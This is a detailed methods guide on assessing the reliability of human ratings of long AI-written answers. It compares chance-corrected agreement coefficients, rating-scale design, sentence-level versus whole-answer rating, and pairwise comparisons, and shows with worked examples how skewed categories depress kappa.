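# How to Establish the Reliability of Human Ratings of Long Free-Text Answers When Kappa Fits Poorly

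## What is rated and what reliability means

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people who judge the same things independently produce ratings that others can rely on. Researchers in medicine, psychology, education and linguistics report it when people reduce something complicated to a category or a score. It is now also used for prose replies from AI systems, which people rate for qualities such as relevance, clarity and harmlessness. Anyone who wants to act on those ratings first needs to know whether another pair of readers would have given much the same ones.

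Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI system what to do about a sore knee. The system writes four paragraphs on rest, ice and gentle exercise, and suggests taking ibuprofen for a few days. Two physicians independently mark the reply as relevant or not, clear or not, and harmless or not. Both mark it relevant and clear. The first marks it harmless, but the second marks it not harmless because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

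The answer here is the four paragraphs of free text. A rating is the category that a physician gives the answer, such as "harmless". Agreement statistics use only the ratings, so they leave out much else, including the physicians' reasons. If both physicians had marked "not harmless", one because of the ibuprofen and the other because the system never told the patient to have a swollen knee examined, the calculation would count a match. Each quality needs its own calculation because physicians who agree about clarity may well disagree about harm.

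How much agreement to expect depends on how much interpretation the rating requires. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelled data in education, contrasts low-inference tasks, such as counting the words a student spoke, with high-inference tasks, such as deciding whether a ten-second pause shows deep thought or distraction. Thomas and colleagues expect lower agreement on high-inference tasks, and often accept it. Judging whether a four-paragraph answer is clear is a high-inference task.

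### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement means that raters give the same rating, while reliability, in the stricter sense, means that their ratings consistently distinguish the rated items from one another. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, a methods paper from medicine, makes nearly the same distinction and reports that researchers regularly use the terms interchangeably.

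Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, use invented data to show that agreement can be low when reliability is high, and the reverse. Three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. In one set of ratings, the second judge always scores two points above the first, and the third two points above the second. The judges never agree on a score, but they all put the counsellors in the same order. Reliability is therefore perfect if only the order matters, but poor if the scores themselves matter. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the people rated, is 1.00 when the calculation ignores the judges' different levels and 0.18 when it counts them as error. In another set, nearly all the scores are 4 or 5, but the judges don't put the counsellors in a consistent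 order, so agreement is high and reliability is low. Tinsley and Weiss note that this could be because the counsellors really are alike or because the judges used the scale badly.

Ratings of AI answers can be ambiguous in the same way. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, evaluators scored AI answers about recovery from lower-back surgery. For relevance, the intraclass correlation was 0.154 for a single rater, so only about 15% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. For the average of three raters, it was 0.353. The figures for overall quality were much higher, at 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the average of three. The low figure for relevance is a good reason not to rank the systems by their relevance scores. But it does not by itself show that the raters disagreed strongly, because nearly uniform scores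 for answers that were nearly all relevant could also produce a low figure.

Tinsley and Weiss hold that the distinction between agreement and reliability disappears for unordered categories, because two ratings either match or do not. This is almost right for yes-or-no ratings, but part of the distinction remains. If two physicians both mark all of a hundred answers harmless, they agree perfectly, but their ratings do not distinguish any answer from another.

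Validity is whether the ratings are right, which is separate from reliability. If both physicians in the warfarin example overlooked the drug's name in the question and marked the answer harmless, they would agree completely and both be wrong. A third physician in the same hurry would probably make the same mistake. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), the standard survey of these measures for language data, compares such raters to two witnesses who "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Careful raters can also agree on invalid ratings. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a study that defines student engagement as raising hands. Annotators can count hands with near-perfect agreement and miss every student who is engaged but quiet, because the fault is in the definition.

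Reliability still comes first in practice. Artstein and Poesio reason that if raters contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material, and that in both cases nobody can yet treat the ratings as correct.

### Two raters in one table

With two raters and two categories, all the information about agreement fits into four cells. Say the physicians go on to rate 100 answers for clarity:

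| | Second physician: clear | Second physician: not clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: clear | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| First physician: not clear | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The cells where the two ratings match lie on the diagonal from upper left to lower right. Percent agreement is their sum divided by the number of answers, (45 + 35) / 100 = 80%. The other two cells count the disagreements. Only the second physician was satisfied on 15 answers and only the first on 5, so the second is somewhat more lenient. The totals in the margins also show this difference, and the corrections for chance will use them.

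### Why researchers began to correct for chance

Early work on rater agreement used only the raw proportion of cases on which raters agreed. Banerjee and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond Kappa* that this measure is flawed because some matches would occur even if the raters had no shared tendency to classify the same cases the same way.

The University of York's teaching page on kappa, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, illustrates the problem with three invented observers. Observer A says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases and "no" to the other 80. B also says "yes" to 20 and "no" to 80, and agrees with A on 80 cases. C says "no" to every case and also agrees with A on 80. B and C therefore have the same percent agreement with A, although C could have answered without looking at a single case. Percent agreement would likewise favor a physician who ticked "clear" on every form without reading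 it.

The page also cites a study by Barrett and colleagues (1990), who asked a panel whether caesarean sections for fetal distress had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If the members had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 50%. If each had called a random 80% of the operations appropriate, their expected agreement would have been 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, more than the 60% for the lowest pair. A reader cannot tell how much of the agreement reflects judgement without knowing what share of the operations the panel called appropriate.

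Raw agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people who choose at random, with each category equally likely, will match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Scott, who proposed one of the first corrections for chance agreement in 1955, therefore called percent agreement "biased in favor of dimensions with a small number of categories", in a passage that Artstein and Poesio quote. A form that offers only "clear" and "not clear" will tend to show higher raw agreement than one with a middle category, even if the raters understand clarity no better.

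Some researchers still report only raw agreement, with no correction for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, counts five papers that do this. One of them reports 95.9% agreement on a two-way label for the outcome of web tasks. That may be an excellent result, but nobody can tell without knowing how the labels divided between the two outcomes.

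### The general formula

Most corrections have the same form:

chance-corrected agreement = (percent agreement − chance baseline) / (1 − chance baseline)

Observed agreement and the chance baseline are both expressed as proportions, so 80% becomes 0.80. The chance baseline is the agreement expected without shared judgement, under the coefficient's assumptions. The coefficient is the agreement the raters reached above this baseline, divided by the most they could have reached above it. If the baseline for the clarity ratings is 0.50, the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the physicians achieved 60% of the agreement available above the baseline. Complete agreement gives 1, agreement at the baseline gives 0, and anything lower gives a negative value.

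For two raters, percent agreement is an undisputed count, but the baseline it is compared with is an assumption. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that this baseline comes from a model of how ratings would fall if the agreement of interest were absent, and that nobody observes it separately from the data. The familiar coefficients differ mainly in which model they use.

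### How each coefficient sets its baseline

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, calculates the baseline from each rater's own category shares. The first physician marked 50% of the answers clear and the second marked 60%. If they had kept those shares but ignored the answers, both would have marked "clear" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of them and "not clear" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The baseline is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.60. For the invented observers on the University of York page, the same method gives a kappa of 0.37 for A and B and 0 for A and C, so kappa distinguishes the two pairs where percent agreement could not.

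Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, pools all raters' ratings and calculates the baseline from each category's share of the pool. The two physicians together gave 200 ratings, 110 of them "clear", so the shares are 0.55 and 0.45 and the baseline is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The coefficient also works for more than two raters, in which case the percent agreement in the formula becomes an average over pairs of raters. If two of three physicians mark an answer harmless and the third does not, one of the three pairs matches, so the answer contributes one third. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa with two raters equals Scott's older coefficient, pi, which also pools ratings, rather than Cohen's kappa.

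Artstein and Poesio say the two baselines differ in interpretation. Cohen's baseline is the agreement expected by chance between the particular people who did the rating, while a pooled baseline is the agreement expected by chance between any two raters, treated as interchangeable. Someone who plans to give the remaining thousand answers to new physicians will usually care about interchangeable raters.

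Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For unordered categories, the expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random without replacement from the whole pool differ. This makes alpha almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small adjustment for sample size that shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Alpha also works when some raters skipped some answers, whereas Fleiss' kappa in its usual form needs the same number of ratings for every answer. And alpha can treat close ratings on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to choosing among these measures, mistakenly equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa, which does not pool the ratings as alpha does.

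Fixed-baseline kappa sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of categories, however often the raters used each one. It assumes that a rater without judgement would choose every category equally often, so the baseline for two categories is always 0.50. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein introduced the idea in 1954 and called their coefficient S. Other papers call it Randolph's kappa or, with two categories, PABAK.

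The four coefficients for the clarity ratings are shown below, all at 80% agreement. The baseline given for alpha is 1 minus its expected disagreement.

| Coefficient | Where the baseline comes from | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each physician's own shares | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Fleiss' kappa | shares of all ratings pooled | 0.505 | 0.596 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled ratings, adjusted for sample size | 0.503 | 0.598 |
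| Fixed-baseline kappa | number of categories | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The choice hardly matters here because the physicians used the two categories about equally often. The coefficients differ slightly more in an example from Artstein and Poesio, in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One labels 30 of them statements and the other 40, and they agree on 70. Fixed-baseline kappa is 0.40, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled coefficient is 0.341. Part of this order is guaranteed, because with two raters the pooled coefficient is never higher than either of the other two.

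Real judgements of AI output can suit kappa this well. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators who judged the same contest made the same pick in 72.1% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. These figures imply chance agreement of about 52%, close to the 50% that an even split would give, so the picks must have been close to evenly divided.

A coefficient of 0 means only that agreement equals the baseline its inventor chose. Menzner and Leidner therefore advise researchers to name their main baseline in advance rather than pick the most favourable result afterwards. This advice matters most when nearly all the ratings are in one category, because Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa can then fall towards zero while newer coefficients such as Gwet's AC1 stay high on the same data.

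## Writing the rating categories

Agreement statistics depend on the categories in the rating form. If one question covers two qualities, or if its levels do not form a scale, no later calculation can repair the ratings. Some coefficients, such as fixed-baseline kappa, also depend directly on the number of categories, so changing that number can change the coefficient even when the raters behave exactly as before.

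### Separating the qualities

With the simplest form, raters judge only whether an answer is good, and each rater decides what that means. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank long AI-written research reports and also rate particular qualities of each. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage. Another expert gave much more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. Two such experts could agree about every quality of a report and still disagree about whether it was good.

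Separate questions avoid this, but a long list of them will overlap. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) started from the rating scheme for Med-PaLM, Google's medical language models, which had separate criteria for the extent and the likelihood of possible harm. They merged the two into "harmfulness" and asked three doctors whether any criterion in the draft was confusing, overlapped with another or was unnecessary. The doctors also simplified the wording, so that raters comparing two answers had to say which "poses a higher risk of causing harm". Raters using a merged criterion must weigh an unlikely but severe harm against a likely but minor one, so its definition should specify how to do that.

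*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) separately defines relevance, completeness and clarity for evaluating ChatInvent, an AI assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. Relevance depends on how much of the answer bears on the request, and completeness on how much of the required information it includes. Clarity covers layout, logical flow and readability, whether or not the content is correct, relevant or complete. By these definitions, a reply to the warfarin patient that gave plain advice on rest and ice but never mentioned when to see a doctor would be relevant and clear, but incomplete.

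Harmlessness needs the same care because raters easily confuse it with correctness. An answer that gives the wrong decade for warfarin's discovery is incorrect but harmless. An answer in which every statement is true can still be harmful if it leaves out a warning the patient needed. A team can check whether any two qualities are distinct by writing one answer that passes on the first and fails on the second, and another that does the reverse. If nobody can write both answers, raters probably won't be able to judge the two qualities separately.

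Good definitions do not guarantee agreement. When five experts rated 30 of ChatInvent's answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and "scope adherence" (whether the assistant kept to its intended tasks). The experts could see a note on what each answer should include, which was almost a checklist for completeness but probably helped much less with the other qualities. Some of the low values may also be due to most ratings falling in the same category. Pooling all four qualities gave a kappa of 0.54, but Granqvist and colleagues point out that differences between the qualities inflate this figure, which is another reason to calculate agreement separately for each quality.

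### How many levels

With two levels, a rater who finds one confusing sentence in an otherwise clear answer must either ignore it or fail the whole answer. Adding a middle level lets the rater record the flaw without failing the answer. Five levels require finer distinctions, which two raters may draw in different places.

Merging levels can never lower percent agreement, because two ratings that matched before the merger still match after it. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), a study of whether language models can reproduce the reactions of online communities, three annotators judged tone on four levels, which the researchers then merged into "accepted" and "rejected". Agreement between the first two annotators rose from 85.0% to 94.7%, and agreement for the other two pairs rose from 88–89% to about 95%. Yet Fleiss' kappa for the merged ratings was only 0.380. These figures imply about 92% agreement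 by chance, which means that the annotators accepted roughly 96% of the items and the merged ratings varied very little.

Whether finer scales are more reliable depends on the measure. Raters match exactly less often when a scale has more levels, but correlations and the intraclass correlation can rise because raters can record smaller differences between answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people rated language more consistently on finer scales. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The scale hardly seemed to matter, with intraclass correlations for the whole panel of 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953.

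Those figures describe the average of 12 people, which removes most individual error. The standard Spearman–Brown formula converts them to about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. The gap is wider, but the finest scale still does not come out highest. The students could also give fractional scores, so even the 0–5 scale had many more than six levels, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether to use two levels or three. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) covers three-point scales, but with AI models as the raters. When the models rated the sentiment of a text, these scales gave the lowest correlations with human labels, at 0.87 to 0.90.

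Three levels seem a sensible start for two experts who must read hundreds of long answers. A team that wants five can merge some of them later, provided it decides how before it sees any agreement figures, but it can't split three levels into five afterwards. The middle level needs its own definition, or raters will use it to mean "I'm not sure". A separate "cannot judge" box lets them record that uncertainty, and the analyst can treat it as a missing rating.

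### Levels that do not form a scale

In the ChatInvent study, raters labelled scope adherence "Below Target", "On Target" or "Above Target". The two outer labels are opposite faults, and either is worse than "On Target". A coefficient with ordered weights, which give partial credit for near misses, would treat "below" against "above" as the largest possible disagreement, although both raters think the assistant failed. It would treat "below" against "on" as a small disagreement, although the raters disagree about whether anything is wrong. Granqvist and colleagues warn that ordered weights do not suit this quality. Their raters also interpreted "Below Target" very differently, applying it to anywhere from 1 to 13 of the 30 answers.

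The same problem arises with "too short, about right, too long", and with medical advice that can be too cautious or not cautious enough. The remedy is to ask raters first whether the answer is acceptable and then, only if it is not, in which direction it errs. The first question gives a two-level rating. The second gives unordered categories, which the analyst can compare on the answers that both raters marked unacceptable.

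### A three-level scheme for relevance, clarity and harmlessness

The scheme below is an example and would need a pilot before use. Each level describes something a rater can check, because words such as "somewhat" or "mostly" leave raters to set their own thresholds.

| Quality | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does the content bear on the question? | Relevant: every paragraph helps with what the person asked | Partly relevant: some paragraphs help, but at least one could go without loss | Not relevant: no paragraph helps |
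| Clarity: after one reading, could the person repeat the advice? | Clear: yes, including the details | Partly clear: the main advice, but not all the details | Not clear: not even the main advice |
| Harmlessness: what could happen to a person who followed the answer? | Harmless: no foreseeable harm | Possibly harmful: minor and passing harm, or serious harm only in circumstances that the question gives no sign of | Harmful: serious harm is foreseeable from what the question says |

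Each quality also needs a rule about what to ignore. For relevance, raters ignore errors and omissions. For clarity, they ignore whether the advice is right. For harmlessness, they assume the reader understands the answer correctly, since otherwise every unclear answer would also count as possibly harmful. They do count a missing warning when the answer's advice needs one.

The reply that suggested ibuprofen to the warfarin patient is then relevant, clear and harmful, because the patient had mentioned taking warfarin. A plain account of the knee's anatomy would be clear and harmless but not relevant. Sound advice written in clinical abbreviations would be relevant and harmless but not clear. A reply recommending exercises that might make the knee sorer for a few days would be possibly harmful. The written instructions should include examples like these, and the most useful ones are near the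 border between two levels, where raters hesitate.

A revised definition is hard to evaluate if the material changes with it. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026) had five annotators sort 100 texts using a first definition of questions that call for a long answer. Gwet's AC1 was 0.65. The researchers refined the definition using the annotators' comments and ran a second round on longer questions from another source, including borderline cases. AC1 fell to 0.55, but because the material had also changed, the fall does not show that the new wording was worse. Drawing both rounds at random from the same material would have made the comparison fair.

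### Whole answers or single sentences

A long answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. A rater can give the whole answer one rating, or rate each sentence separately and have the ratings combined by a rule. *LONGQAEVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), whose framework is also called CQA-Eval, compared the two methods.

The study used 100 questions that patients had asked an online clinic. Each question had one answer from physicians and one from each of two older language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which made 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians rated the pairs in two groups of three, so each pair had three raters. They alternated between batches of whole-answer ratings and batches of sentence ratings. In the sentence batches, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

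The physicians rated their agreement with three statements on a five-level scale from "disagree" to "agree": that the answer aligned with current medical knowledge, that it addressed the specific question, and that it communicated contraindications or risks. Bologna and colleagues then merged the five levels into three because, they reasoned, the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variability but nothing useful. They also combined each physician's sentence ratings into a two-level rating of the answer. They measured agreement between physicians with fixed-baseline kappa.

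Because the baseline is 1 divided by the number of categories, the three-level results start from 0.333 and the two-level results from 0.50. This makes the coefficients hard to compare, but the formula runs backwards easily. With k categories:

percent agreement = coefficient × (1 − 1/k) + 1/k

The table gives each coefficient with the percent agreement it implies. For correctness, a coefficient of 0.90 on three levels implies 0.90 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 93% agreement, and 0.88 on two levels implies 0.88 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 94%. Bologna and colleagues report the sentence results in pairs, and I assume that the three-level figure comes first.

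| Quality | Whole answer, three levels | Single sentences, three levels | Sentences combined, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 (83%) | 0.90 (93%) | 0.88 (94%) |
| Relevance | 0.71 (81%) | 0.32 (55%) | 0.29 (65%) |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 (49%) | 0.43 (62%) | 0.27 (64%) |

Between the last two columns, every coefficient falls while every percentage rises. For communicating risks, the coefficient drops from 0.43 to 0.27 even though the physicians agreed slightly more often. The change in the number of categories accounts for the whole drop, since the coefficient on two levels would have been only 0.24 if agreement had stayed at 62%.

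Bologna and colleagues conclude that sentence ratings suit factual qualities, which a rater can check one statement at a time, but that relevance should be rated on the whole answer. Their definition of relevance supports the second point, because it requires an answer to address "all the concerns included in the question", which a single sentence can rarely do. One physician might mark a useful sentence down for covering only half the question, while another might give it credit for the half it covers. A definition written for sentences might have reduced this disagreement.

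The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. Agreement on sentences may have been higher mainly because so few of them were wrong. Across the three sources of answers, average correctness was 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1 for sentences and 0.78 to 0.93 for whole answers. If those averages roughly equal the share of favourable ratings, two physicians who ignored the text but kept the same shares would agree on about 94% of sentences, which is as often as the real physicians did. They would agree on about 78% of whole answers, compared with 83% for the real physicians.

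Agreement on communicating risks was poor with both methods. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the task is hard in itself, because the rater has to think of what an answer should have mentioned but did not. The form may have made it harder by not offering a "not applicable" option. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and an answer to that may not need to mention risks, so a physician could defend choosing "disagree", "neutral" or "agree". When the physicians rated six pairs a second time, they repeated their own whole-answer rating of risks only 47.2% of the time, about as often as they matched a colleague. Six pairs are very few, but the result suggests that even individual physicians did not apply the category consistently.

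When raters score a whole answer, their view of one quality may also affect their score for another. The physicians' own answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters took length as a sign of quality. If so, the whole-answer correctness scores partly measured how complete the answers were.

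Physicians took 459.8 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239.3 seconds to rate it as a whole. They found the sentence ratings harder and were no more confident in them. Rating three sentences instead of six took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. Three sentences are therefore enough for estimating an average over many answers, but not for finding rare harm, because a random three sentences from an eight-sentence answer will miss a single dangerous one more often than not.

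#### The rule that combines the sentences

In the two-level verdicts, an answer failed on correctness if it had at least one incorrect sentence, but passed on relevance or communicating risks if it had at least one good sentence. Such rules can create or remove disagreement even when the underlying ratings stay the same.

Suppose two physicians rate six sentences of the warfarin reply for correctness. The first marks only the ibuprofen sentence incorrect, and the second marks none. They agree on five of the six sentences, or 83%. If one incorrect sentence fails the whole answer, their verdicts differ. If the verdict follows the majority of sentences, both rate the answer correct. Now suppose the second physician instead marks only the exercise sentence incorrect. They agree on just four sentences, but under the first rule both fail the answer, for different reasons.

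The published 65% agreement on relevance is odd if one relevant sentence out of six is enough for an answer to pass, because almost every answer should then pass and the physicians should rarely differ. At 65% agreement, more than one verdict in six must have been a failure, meaning that a physician found no relevant sentence in the answer. Yet the same physicians gave the whole answers average relevance scores of 0.70 to 0.94. Perhaps the 65% came from a slightly different rule than the one in the text. Anyone who publishes combined verdicts should state the exact rule and also report the agreement on individual sentences.

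A strict rule makes sense for harmlessness, since one dangerous instruction can hurt a patient however good the rest of the answer is. But raters who score only individual sentences will miss an omitted warning, and they can miss a danger that arises only from two sentences together, such as a dose in one and a frequency in the next. A reasonable compromise is to rate harmlessness on the whole answer and have the rater mark the sentence or name the omission that caused a low rating.

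### Comparing two answers

Raters can also read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, which spares them from deciding where "clear" ends and "partly clear" begins. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 such choices between "deep research" reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching many sources. Three of the 16 experts they recruited, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. The experts saw the two reports side by side in random order, without the systems' names, and could not choose a tie.

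When neither side is favoured, each receives about half the choices, and the chance baseline is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The general formula then becomes very simple:

kappa = (percent agreement − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 2 × percent agreement − 1

Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Twice 0.714 minus 1 is 0.428, the Fleiss' kappa that Lv and colleagues report. In this format, kappa is therefore percent agreement on a different scale, which can make differences look larger. For example, kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and 0.348 for reports on the arts, which corresponds to agreement of about 75% and 67%.

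All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. They clearly shared some standard, but one expert disagreed with the other two on more than 40% of pairs.

Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports beforehand and kept the two best for each question, which made the choices harder. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agree more when the systems differ clearly in quality, so an easier set would probably have given a higher kappa. But Lv and colleagues also reviewed any batch whose kappa fell below 0.4 and sent some pairs back for fresh judgement, which may have raised the final kappa.

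The result of the simple formula also depends on how the analyst labels the choices. If two raters each prefer system A over system B in 90% of pairs, and their exceptions fall independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. When the form shuffles the sides and the analyst records "left" or "right", the baseline is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. When the analyst records "A" or "B", the baseline is 0.82 and kappa is 0. Both results are correct. The first reflects the raters' shared preference for A, while the second means they do not agree about which pairs are the exceptions. A report on paired comparisons should state which labels were used.

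#### Ties

Allowing ties adds a third category, so the formula no longer holds. Hwang and colleagues let their experts tie reports in their rankings, and counted a tie against a clear preference as a disagreement. Agreement was 55.0%. They write that half credit for such cases would raise it to 82.9%, but that cannot be right as stated, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would be consistent with 82.9%. In either case, the treatment of ties changed the result by more than most changes in the raters' behaviour could.

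A form can also offer two kinds of tie. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared items using four labels, two of them ties. All three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items, and all three differed on 5, so any two annotators agreed on about 78% of items on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 0.25, as expected if the four labels were about equally common. For medical answers, "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable" would be useful ties, because a single "tie" label covers two situations with very different consequences.

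#### What a comparison leaves out

A forced choice shows only which answer is better, not whether either is safe. Suppose one reply tells the warfarin patient to take ibuprofen for three days and another recommends it for three weeks. Both physicians choose the first. A hundred similar pairs would give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though every answer was harmful.

Overall preferences are also weak evidence about particular qualities. Jahan and colleagues scored pairs of answers on nine qualities with automatic tools, then used the scores to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors of preference. Relevance had a negative weight, perhaps because both answers were usually about equally relevant. This does not show that readers dislike relevance, since a quality on which two answers do not differ cannot influence the choice between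 them, however important it is.

Hwang and colleagues found something similar when they compared an AI judge's relevance scores with human opinion. In the part of the study where experts had written their own questions, the scores matched the experts' overall preferences in 22.7% of pairs and their direct judgements of relevance in 54.7%. Hwang and colleagues recommend overall comparisons for ranking systems and separate ratings for measuring a single quality.

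Separate ratings take longer. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and about 90 minutes with separate ratings, although the longer time included checking citations. A quicker form could have the rater mark each answer for harmlessness and then choose between the two answers. The harmlessness ratings would still need a separate agreement analysis, and if nearly every answer is harmless, the baseline for those ratings will be far above one half.

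## Testing on a pilot whether chance correction fits

When nearly every answer is harmless, two physicians can agree on 94% of their harmlessness ratings and still have a low kappa. Some teams then drop kappa and report only percent agreement. In a pilot, two people rate the same small set of answers before the main round. The results show whether kappa is likely to be low and whether the cause is the raters, the definitions or the mix of answers.

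### Reasons for setting kappa aside

Kappa can be calculated for free-text answers once each expert has chosen "harmless" or "harmful", because the calculation uses only those choices, however long the answers are. Free text is a good reason to reject kappa only if the experts just wrote comments, which have no categories to compare. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, calculate alpha for whole newspaper articles. Five observers judged whether articles about an election, 40 in total, made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when disagreements between closer categories counted less and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally. The observers skipped some articles and supplied only 159 of 200 possible ratings, so missing ratings are also a poor reason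 to reject chance correction.

A disappointing result is no reason either, because raters who really do disagree also get a low kappa.

The main difficulties are heavy skew, a category that nobody uses, and too few answers with two ratings, and these tend to occur together. For example, if 4% of a system's answers are harmful, a random pilot of 20 answers has about a 44% chance of containing no harmful answers.

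### The same agreement with two different kappas

Suppose two physicians rate 200 answers, and the analyst merges the two lower levels of harmlessness into "harmful" to keep the table small. The invented results below are for two sets of answers, one mostly harmless and one evenly split between harmless and harmful.

| | Mostly harmless set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians: harmless | 186 | 94 |
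| Both physicians: harmful | 2 | 94 |
| Only the first: harmful | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second: harmful | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance baseline | 0.9232 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the mostly harmless set, each physician marks 192 answers harmless and 8 harmful, or shares of 0.96 and 0.04. The baseline is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0168 / 0.0768 = 0.22. In the balanced set, each physician uses both categories 100 times, so the baseline is 0.50 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88.

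Counting disagreements makes it easier to see why kappa differs between the two sets. The physicians disagree on 12 answers in each. If they had assigned categories at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed on about 15 answers in the mostly harmless set (0.0768 × 200) and on 100 in the balanced set. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. Twelve is nearly as many as chance would produce in the mostly harmless set, but only about an eighth of the number expected in the balanced set.

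The next table keeps agreement at 94%, with 6 disagreements in each direction, and changes only how many of the matching ratings are "harmful".

| Answers both call harmful | Share of ratings that are "harmless" | Disagreements expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 50% | 100 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 82% | 59 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 92% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 96% | 15 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 97% | 12 | −0.03 |

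As one category becomes more common, kappa falls slowly at first and then very steeply. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) warn against using kappa once one category exceeds 60% of cases, in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. That threshold seems too low for raters who agree this often, because their kappa would still be about 0.875 at 60%.

The last two rows differ in only two answers, which change from harmful to harmless in both physicians' ratings. An estimate that depends on two answers is imprecise. Both the mostly harmless set and the balanced set contain 200 answers, but the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about −0.07 to 0.51 in the first and 0.81 to 0.95 in the second.

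Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same problem. Both are also 0.22 for the mostly harmless set, and *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) describes the problem in versions for several raters. Gwet's AC1 would stay high because its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the ratings become more one-sided.

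### When a rater uses only one category

If both physicians mark all 200 answers harmless, percent agreement and the baseline are both 1, so kappa is (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined.

If the first physician marks every answer harmless and the second marks 8 harmful, they agree on 96% of the answers. The chance baseline is also 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.04 = 0.96, so kappa is 0 no matter how carefully the second physician chose the 8 answers.

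Published tables can hide the difference between these cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) reports on pairs of clinicians in Thailand who assessed patients for personality disorders. One pair assessed ten patients. For dependent personality disorder, both clinicians said "no" for nine patients and they disagreed about the tenth, which gave a kappa of 0. For histrionic personality disorder, both said "no" for all ten, and the paper prints a kappa of 1.000. The two results differ because of a single patient, and neither shows whether the two clinicians would recognise the same cases.

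Ten of the paper's 48 kappas are printed as 1.000 although neither clinician diagnosed anyone with the disorder. Leaving them out lowers the average from 0.82 to 0.77. The statistics program SPSS did not calculate kappa when one clinician had used a single category, which is less misleading than printing 1.000.

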